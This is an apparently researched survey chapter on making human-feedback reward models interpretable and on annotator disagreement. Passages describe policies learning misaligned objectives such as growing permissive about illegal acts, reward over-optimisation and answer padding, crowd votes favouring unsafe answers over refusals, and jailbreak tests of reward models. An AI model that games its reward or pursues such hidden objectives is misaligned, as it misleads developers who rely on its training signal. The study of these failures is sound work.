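Human feedback does little on its own to make an agent's goals clearer, because training on it usually replaces a readable reward function with a neural network that people can't read. But feedback also leaves a record of people's choices. Researchers have built tools that turn these records, and the networks trained on them, into rules or descriptions that a person can check. These tools have exposed problems, though often with some loss of accuracy.

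The claim that human feedback makes an agent's goals easier to understand could refer to the feedback data, the learned reward or the finished policy, and understanding one does not guarantee understanding the others. A company may know which answers its annotators preferred without knowing what its reward model learned from those preferences. Even if the company fully understood the reward model, a policy trained with it could behave unexpectedly in a new situation.

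Leike and colleagues expected a separate reward model to make an agent's goals easier to understand, but they gave an argument for this and did not test it. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* treats explanations as something developers must add. It calls them critical and underdeveloped at every stage from building an agent to deploying it, and recommends tools such as decision trees and policy summaries. In its account, people need explanations to guide an agent well, so the main benefit is that explanations improve feedback.

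Learned rewards are still worth studying. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, point out that a learned reward describes what people prefer, defines what the agent should do, and causally connects the two. A readable one would therefore be very informative.

### A score without a reason

A reward model can score one answer to a tax question above another without indicating whether the higher-scoring answer is more accurate, more polite or just longer. The score comes from a network with millions or billions of parameters, and the human labels it was trained on usually don't include reasons either.

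More than one reward may fit the same labels. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably likes Brown's small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet. People dismiss the alphabetical explanation without thinking about it. A standard preference model lacks that common sense, so it treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

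The problem is easy to see when the score is a weighted sum of an option's features. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between two options and $w$ is the list of weights, the probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(w\cdot\delta)$. Now take any other list of weights $v$ for which $v\cdot\delta = 0$ on every labelled pair. Then

$$\sigma\big((w+v)\cdot\delta\big) = \sigma(w\cdot\delta)$$

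so the weights $w+v$ explain the labels exactly as well as $w$ does.

For example, suppose that in every labelled pair one answer has one more source and one more paragraph than the other. A reward of one point per source, one point per paragraph, or half a point per source and half a point per paragraph would fit the labels equally well, because each scores the two answers one point apart. But if a new answer has five extra paragraphs and no extra sources, the per-source reward adds nothing, the per-paragraph reward adds 5 points, and the mixed reward adds 2.5. A policy trained on the per-paragraph reward would learn to pad its answers, and more labels of the same kind would not distinguish the three rewards.

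Real answers vary in more ways than this, so a large and varied set of labels rules out many wrong rewards, but not those that differ from the intended reward only on answers unlike any in the data. The over-optimisation experiments showed that training pushes the policy towards such answers, so the ambiguity matters most when developers optimise the policy heavily.

### What annotators rewarded

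Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyse the labels directly. Their method has three steps:

1. For each pair of answers, a text-embedding model converts both answers into lists of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such numbers into a few features that people can describe in words, then expresses the difference using 32 features. Only about four of them are active for a typical pair.
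2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller version of GPT-5 applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these judgements do not match its values.
3. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the annotators' choices.

The regression has the form

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

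where $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ the first answer has, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ come from the data. A positive $\beta_j$ means that annotators tended to choose answers with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

The first two steps do not use the annotators' choices, so a developer can run them before paying for any labels. This is useful because annotators cannot express a preference about something that never varies between the answers. In two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they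 differed much more in content.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. They then predicted the choices from the features alone and compared the results with an ordinary reward model's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.700 on votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the reward model scored 0.716. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the features recovered only 30%. The average across the seven datasets was 67%.

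A few readable features can explain much of what a reward model learns from some datasets but little of what it learns from others. The method analyzes only the answers, so some of what these features miss may depend on the prompt.

The table shows how some features changed the predicted chance that annotators would choose an answer.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
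|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a firm opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
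| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The refusal result is the most worrying. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences.

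The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The reported gain of 37% is in percentage points. Guessing would give 25%. Performance on the other questions did not measurably change.

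This is good evidence that readable features can help developers find and repair specific labels. But the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and the test did not involve a policy trained on it. The judgement that the voters were wrong also came from the researchers, not the method, after they saw what the voters had rewarded.

The same correction changes LMArena's chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's Elo scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model can lose points in such rankings for refusing toxic requests.

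The features correlate with people's choices but do not prove why anyone chose an answer. The examples behind the sustainability result suggest that Community Alignment's annotators were rejecting answers that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant. This seems more likely than a dislike of environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in general, even for questions where it matters, because a model can learn from features that did not cause people's choices.

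The descriptions are also approximate. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed the check in the second step. In a sample of 5,000 choices with written explanations from annotators, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The method clearly detects something about people's stated reasons, but many descriptions are broad enough to match by chance. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

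### Compressing choices into principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to summarise a dataset in a few sentences. They start with its labels and look for principles that would reproduce them, reversing the approach of Bai and colleagues, who wrote principles and used a model to turn them into labels.

A language model reads each pair along with the annotator's choice and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. It then ranks the rules by the number of times they agree with the annotators minus the number of times they disagree. The highest-ranked rules form the constitution. As a test, a language model uses the constitution to judge new pairs.

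Testing the extracted principles is hard because language models already share many of people's preferences. On a set of ordinary human labels, GPT-4o agreed with annotators slightly less often with the principles than without them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but with 66% when given principles extracted from 65 other pairs. The principles must have contained information about the labels, since GPT-4o's own preferences usually favored the opposite answer.

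The method can also reveal preferences that no developer would write down. A rule to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the choices it applied to, both on PRISM and in votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). This probably means only that the answers annotators liked tended to be longer, not that annotators wanted long-winded answers.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. They warn that someone could select the version that supports a prejudice about a demographic group, and a company could also publish the most flattering one. A constitution also leaves out information, because a few sentences cannot capture every consideration behind thousands of choices. The researchers say a black-box reward model may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

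Movva and colleagues compared their own method with the other on five datasets, taking ten features from theirs and ten principles from the other on each. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features helped to predict people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, and none captured the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. They also found that the two methods complement each other, since many features and principles remained useful when they combined the two sets.

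### Looking inside an ordinary reward model

A reward model may not learn what the labels contain, so developers also need to examine the model. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small open-source reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark each answer for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score.

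Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, with other features held equal, and afterwards it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. From these figures, a developer could see that training had moved the reward in the intended direction, and by how much.

The reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on them. On 8% of pairs, it had agreed with people before this training and disagreed afterwards. Some of the disagreement probably comes from doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed both times. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone also tended to increase disagreement. This kind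 of analysis can only find features that somebody thought to list.

Other tools open up the network. According to Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, reward models are in some ways easier to take apart than chatbots because they produce one number instead of probabilities for tens of thousands of possible words. The final step multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights $w$ and adds up the results. Each layer of the network has contributed to that list through two components, so the score splits exactly into separate contributions:

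$$r = b + w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k} \big(w\cdot a_k + w\cdot m_k\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input to the first layer, $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the two components of layer $k$ add, and $b$ is a constant.

In two widely used reward models with eight billion parameters each, the largest terms in the score were not reliably its most important causes. Nadaf tested this by taking a component's activity while the network read one answer, inserting it while the network read another, and measuring how much the score changed. If the largest terms were the most important causes, ranking components by the size of their terms would give the same order as ranking them by this change, and the correlation would be close to 1. The average correlations for the two models were −0.26 and −0.03.

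A component's contribution can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. The breakdown is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed a component, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones and other components may compensate for the change. Nadaf's experiment covered only two models and about 700 pairs for each, but it is a good reason to distrust an explanation of a reward model until someone has tested it by intervening on the model.

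### Building a readable reward

Developers can make the reward readable from the start. Bewley and colleagues use a decision tree instead of a neural network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities, and each path through the questions ends in a *leaf* with a fixed reward. For example, an aircraft's reward might depend first on whether its altitude is below 50 and then on its distance from another aircraft.

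To build the tree, the algorithm first uses the comparisons to estimate a total score for each flight. The reward in a leaf is then an average over the flights that passed through it:

$$r_l = \sum_i \frac{n_{il}}{n_l}\cdot\frac{g_i}{T_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the estimated total for flight $i$, $T_i$ is its number of time steps, $n_{il}$ is how many of those steps it spent in leaf $l$, and $n_l$ is the number of steps that all flights spent there. Suppose a leaf contains eight steps from a flight that averages 0.2 per step and two from a flight that averages 0.7. Its reward is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.30. The algorithm keeps adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and then prunes questions that contribute little.

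The final trees had around 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read in full. In one tree, for a task in which the agent follows another aircraft, Bewley and colleagues found that the algorithm had correctly learned to penalise altitudes below 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance was 20, because the smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. They could also trace the altitude penalty to 49 comparisons between a flight that had dropped below the threshold and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf. The flight that stayed higher was preferred in all 49.

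Agents trained with trees performed somewhat worse than agents trained with neural networks. On a scale where 0 matches an agent with direct access to the true reward and 1 is no better than random behaviour, the agents trained with trees scored 0.12 on flying in formation and 0.05 on landing, while those trained with neural networks scored 0.00 and 0.014. A developer might well accept this loss to get a reward that an engineer can inspect. However, a program made the comparisons instead of people, and the trees depend on named quantities such as altitude. Nobody has a similar list of measurements for tasks such as answering a question about grief well.

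Reward models based on sparse autoencoders try to find such a list. In *SARM*, the system that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a sparse autoencoder sits halfway through a language model and converts its internal numbers into features. The later layers are gone, and the score is just a weighted sum of the active features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

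where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its learned weight. A feature that responds to unethical or dangerous advice has a negative weight, so it lowers the score. Developers can also edit the weights. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, safe answers to safety questions scored higher, and the scores of other answers hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than a description alone because the researchers intervened and saw the expected effect.

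The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a well-known reward model with about eight billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readability did not reduce quality. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sparse features, because the other models' scores come from a public leaderboard and the models differ in other ways. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the open models in the comparison.

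The readability of the result is also debatable. In the published settings, the largest version chooses from about 65,000 features and uses up to 192 of them for each score, compared with about four in the method of Movva and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and some make a feature sound more meaningful than it is. One feature labelled as covering ethical considerations also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who trusted the label might not realise that the model was partly rewarding a polite sign-off.

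Sparse features can also help when labels are scarce. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 256 directions inside a language model that distinguished good answers from bad ones, then trained a small network on them with about 1,000 labelled examples. Their model was more accurate than most of the conventional reward models they tested on the same data, with less than 1% as many parameters to train. Because the small network mixes the features before producing a score, the score is harder to interpret than a simple weighted sum.

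### Reading goals from a trained policy

People can understand a reward without knowing what the policy has learned from it. To find out, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, examine copies of the policy saved during training. A language model compares successive copies' answers to the same prompts and suggests what the policy is learning to do, such as giving more specific advice.

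The algorithm keeps the suggested objective that explains the largest share of the reward, then uses the prompts where the explanation is still worst to get another suggestion. It also checks that other language models can score each objective consistently and that the policy's score on each one follows a smooth trend during training. The result is a short weighted list of objectives.

To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on it and measured how much of the original reward that policy earned. It consistently earned more than 90% as much as the policy trained on the original reward. That percentage includes what the model would have earned without training, so it doesn't show that the list explained 90% of the reward. If the starting model already earned 80% as much, training on a useless list that changed nothing would still give a result of 80%.

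Results were more modest in a test with people. Participants saw an answer from the original policy and chose the most similar of four answers, each from a different model. They chose the policy trained on the discovered objectives 35.6% of the time and the untrained starting model 20.6% of the time. Random guessing would select each model 25% of the time, so the objectives captured part of the policy's behaviour but left a lot out.

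The method's best result came from a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. The objectives it found included "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", and it found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. Asking a language model to list the objectives found none, and checking against a fixed list of 15 possible objectives found one in 44.1% of runs. Even the best method failed to find a misaligned objective in about four runs out of ten, so developers should run it several times and not take a clean result as proof of safety.

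### Letting people correct the inference

People could also check what a model has inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that lets them do this. A language model lists reasons for choosing different options and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. After a participant chooses a film, the system shows her three inferences, for example that she likes emotional films, and lets her correct them.

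About 900 people tried the system, half on films and half on moral dilemmas, and each made 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named ones also did at least as well as ten chosen by a standard statistical method to capture as much variation as possible, so readability didn't reduce accuracy in this setting.

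Corrections usually improved accuracy further. On dilemmas, letting people remove wrong conclusions added 4.5 points, and letting them adjust the strength of each conclusion added 2.3. On films, adjustments added 2.6 points, but removals lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Participants still clearly preferred the summaries based on those removals. People can therefore feel better understood by a system that predicts their choices no better, so their approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is right.

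The approach may also be harder to apply to chatbots. Ten dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between films or dilemmas, while fifteen captured only 6% of the variation between language models' answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the language-model case with people.

### What the feedback itself contributes

Most of the gain in these studies comes from the added tools, because they work without human feedback. Bewley and colleagues built readable trees from preferences generated by a program. Findeis and colleagues' method accepts labels from AI systems, and Chen and colleagues' method works with any explicit reward. Hand-written rewards also start out easier to read than learned ones. A reader can see that OpenAI's backflip function ignores the landing, whereas finding the same omission in a neural network would take investigation. Direct preference optimisation doesn't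 produce a separate reward model to investigate.

A readable formula can still lead to unexpected behaviour, as with the agents that collected intermediate rewards and never reached the goal. Feedback has the advantage of recording judgements about concrete behaviour. Developers can, for example, trace a suspicious penalty to 49 comparisons, or find the 1,000 votes that most strongly led a model to penalise refusals. Annotators can also write down their reasons, which a formula does not contain, although people often describe their own reasons poorly.

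A direct test would show people a hand-written reward and a learned one for the same task, and ask them to predict how an agent trained on each would behave. None of these experiments did that. Chen and colleagues came closest when they showed people examples of a policy's answers changing during training and asked which of four objectives the changes illustrated. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time with examples that their method had selected and 25.5% of the time with random examples, which is about the same as guessing.

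## Conflicting and ambiguous feedback: noise or information?

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better, and how a developer should respond depends on the reason. Random mistakes mostly increase the number of labels needed for training. Differences in values are useful information, but standard training combines them into one score, which can favour an answer that is worse for people on average. Labels from people with no opinion contain no information about values but can still bias the reward if they follow a pattern. Developers can't tell from a label alone which of these reasons explains it.

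### Four causes of conflict

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a friend, and annotators compare two answers. One warmly encourages the loan and the other lists the risks. Most annotators prefer the list of risks, but one chooses the warm answer. She may have pressed the wrong key, or she may have taken "choose the more helpful answer" to mean emotional support when the developer meant information. She may value loyalty above financial safety, or she may have no opinion and have picked the answer on the left.

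*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces conflicting feedback to the material, the task or the annotator, and separates random from systematic variation. A model can learn only the systematic variation, because random variation has no pattern. Accidental errors are mostly random, while differences in values are systematic. An annotator without an opinion may add random variation by guessing, or systematic variation by always picking the longer answer.

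Unclear instructions are hard to detect because each annotator's labels can still be consistent. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will label consistently, and so will someone who always reads it as "supportive". Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, even though it looks like a difference in values.

### How often annotators agree

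In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released the individual labels, which had previously been available only in combined form. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and gives larger disagreements more weight. They called a pair of answers divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

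Other studies report the simple share of matching choices. In *TaP* (2025), the share was nearly 80% for human annotators, above the 60% to 75% given for comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, measured how often people agree with themselves.

| Data | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 10,000 pairs | Four annotators per pair | Kappa 0.27; 39% of pairs divided |
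| HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs | Three to five annotators per pair | Kappa 0.39; 24% of pairs divided |
| *TaP*, 300 pairs | Several annotators | Nearly 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 75 comparisons | Ten people, each repeating their own choices after three days | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which annotators disagreed to find out why. The amount of detail played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, ambiguous requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. In one ambiguous request, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

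Agreement between people is difficult to interpret without knowing how often each person gives the same answer when shown the same pair twice. Suppose everyone has the same preference on every pair and reports it correctly 80% of the time. If one person judges a pair twice, her choices match 68% of the time (both are correct 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time). The choices of two different people also match 68% of the time, so a 68% agreement rate can occur without any difference in values.

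The memory study had too few people (ten) to establish a general rate of self-agreement, and they judged different material. But it shows that self-agreement can be far below 100%. When their original preference was only slight, participants chose the same side again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). Most preference datasets contain no repeated judgements, so nobody can measure self-agreement in them.

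### Random mistakes are the mildest case

If annotators flip a share $f$ of their labels at random, an answer that would have won with probability $p$ now wins with probability

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 1.0 higher than another should win 73.1% of comparisons. If annotators flip 25% of the labels, it wins 61.6%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.47 instead of 1.0. A true gap of 3.0 shrinks to about 0.98. However large the true gap, the win rate can't exceed 75%, so the learned gap can't exceed about 1.10.

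The better answer still scores higher if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but the developer needs about four to five times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better. The policy also favours that answer less strongly. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and $\beta = 1$, the best policy would write the better one 62% of the time instead of 73%. A developer who knows the error rate can include it in the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did.

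Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a more general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. With unlimited comparisons, the learned scores rank answers by their average value if the variation around that average is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Most ordinary noise, such as noise that follows a bell curve, satisfies their conditions.

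The result fails if annotators make more mistakes about some answers than about others. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer a short, correct answer to a longer one if they read it carefully, but a quarter of that group misread it and choose the longer one. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, the short answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and collecting more labels would make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

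Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much extra annotators can help. Their measure is *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, their algorithm's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

where $K$ is the number of trials, $M$ is the number of annotators or other sources judging each trial, and $\omega$ limits how far any source's choice probabilities can drift from the ideal ones, added up over all trials. With 10,000 trials and $\omega = 50$, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves the second at 50. A method that simply pools the labels can do much worse, with regret of around $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 5,000, in the worst case. Shi and colleagues assume that there is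 one ideal set of preferences, so their theory counts a difference in values as an error.

### When pooling favours the wrong answer

Differences in values can mislead a reward model even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose sixty annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, forty value A at 0 and B at 10, and everyone always chooses the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than B, even though the average value of A is 0.6 and that of B is 4.0. The arithmetic is similar in Casper and colleagues' example of an annotator who recognised an answer's merits only some of the time, but here the variation is between people.

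Less decisive annotators would give a better result, because their inconsistent choices would show which preferences are weak. This information is lost when people always choose their favourite. If each annotator instead followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the sixty with a weak preference would choose A only 73% of the time, while the other forty would almost always choose B. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, so B would score higher.

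Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

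Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for information that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model, such as each user's income. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

Borda count and majority rule can select different answers. Suppose sixty annotators rank three answers A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B, and it would have scored A higher if C had not been included.

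The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the sixty who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. Comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer an option, so forty annotators who value B at 10 make the same choices as forty who value it at 0.1.

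Average value is also a debatable target. Calculating it requires putting different people's preferences on a common scale, and anyone who knows how it works can exaggerate their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooled comparisons limit a fanatic's influence because they give little weight to how strongly people feel, but for the same reason they neglect a student who badly needs a grant.

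### How much value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups of people. A distortion of 2 means the method might deliver only half of the best achievable average value.

They assume that every person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to

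$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(b\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

where $u$ is the person's value for an answer and $b$ describes how decisive people are. At $b = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time.

In a hypothetical population, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer wins 99.3% of its comparisons in the small group and 37.8% in the large one, or almost exactly 50% overall. The other answers also win half of their comparisons with one another. All the answers therefore look equally good in the comparisons, although the special one averages 0.20 in value and the others 0.08.

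Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

This is about 1.1 at $b = 1$, 2.5 at $b = 5$ and 5.0 at $b = 10$. Adding more people doesn't help, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. With two or more comparisons per person, a method could in principle learn from the pattern of each person's choices, but the same limit applies to RLHF.

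When the policy can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this limit, or about 6.4 at $b = 5$. When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as it usually does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. The reward model may have learned its scores mainly from comparisons with an answer that the policy can hardly ever write. Those comparisons can reverse the order of the remaining answers, as with answer C above. DPO has the same weakness.

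Nash learning from human feedback uses the winning rates directly instead of fitting a score to each answer. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that existing chatbots deliver only a fraction of the possible value. The exponential result also requires annotators to compare answers quite unlike those the starting policy tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared answers match the policy's typical ones, which is closer to the recommended practice of collecting labels on the model's own answers.

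### Predicting a range of scores

In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One gives every answer a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so the predicted chance that annotators prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

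where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92%. If people disagree more about the first answer and its standard deviation is 2, the chance falls to 69%. The other version divides the scale into fixed levels and predicts a probability for each level.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other, and hid which half each label came from. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness labels. This fell to 53% when it trained on both, so the method had detected a hidden influence on the labels.

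They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table give each answer a score near the bottom of its predicted range, one that the answer has a 99% chance of exceeding.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
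| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from avoiding answers that some labels suggested were very bad; predicting a range didn't help on its own. This is promising for safety, but the experiment tested only the reward models' choices, not a policy trained on them. The conflict in the labels was also between two sets of instructions rather than between people's values.

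Scoring answers cautiously helps when a minority strongly objects to an answer, but not when a minority strongly benefits from one. In the example with sixty and forty annotators, each answer is worth 0 to a large group, so both would get a cautious score of 0. The bell-curve version would still put A's mean above B's, because A wins more than half of the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues found that when annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, standard reward models usually still predict a clear winner, almost as if the annotators had agreed. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice. The researchers' own distributional model was better at recognising pairs that divided annotators, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find prompts where a chatbot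 should ask what the user wants.

### One greeting, three scores

Using a range of scores still assumes that every label reflects someone's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues tested that assumption on two datasets by checking whether each person's labels were consistent.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with chatbots, often about values or controversial topics. They rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with a hidden score from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts rated by the same person, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

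| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. An appendix reports that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent, while the main results report 19.9% at the same similarity threshold. PRISM's participants rated up to four answers to each opening prompt, so many of the appendix's pairs probably contain different answers to the same prompt, which participants were supposed to rate differently. Even in the main results, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

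The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone gave inconsistent ratings to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. A third gave ratings of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's words.

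Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to participants having no opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to measurement faults and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. They chose only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how common each type is among all labels. They also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why every greeting ended up in the "no opinion" group. Some of the inconsistency may also have come from comparison, since participants often saw several answers side by side and a plain greeting might look worse next to a friendlier one.

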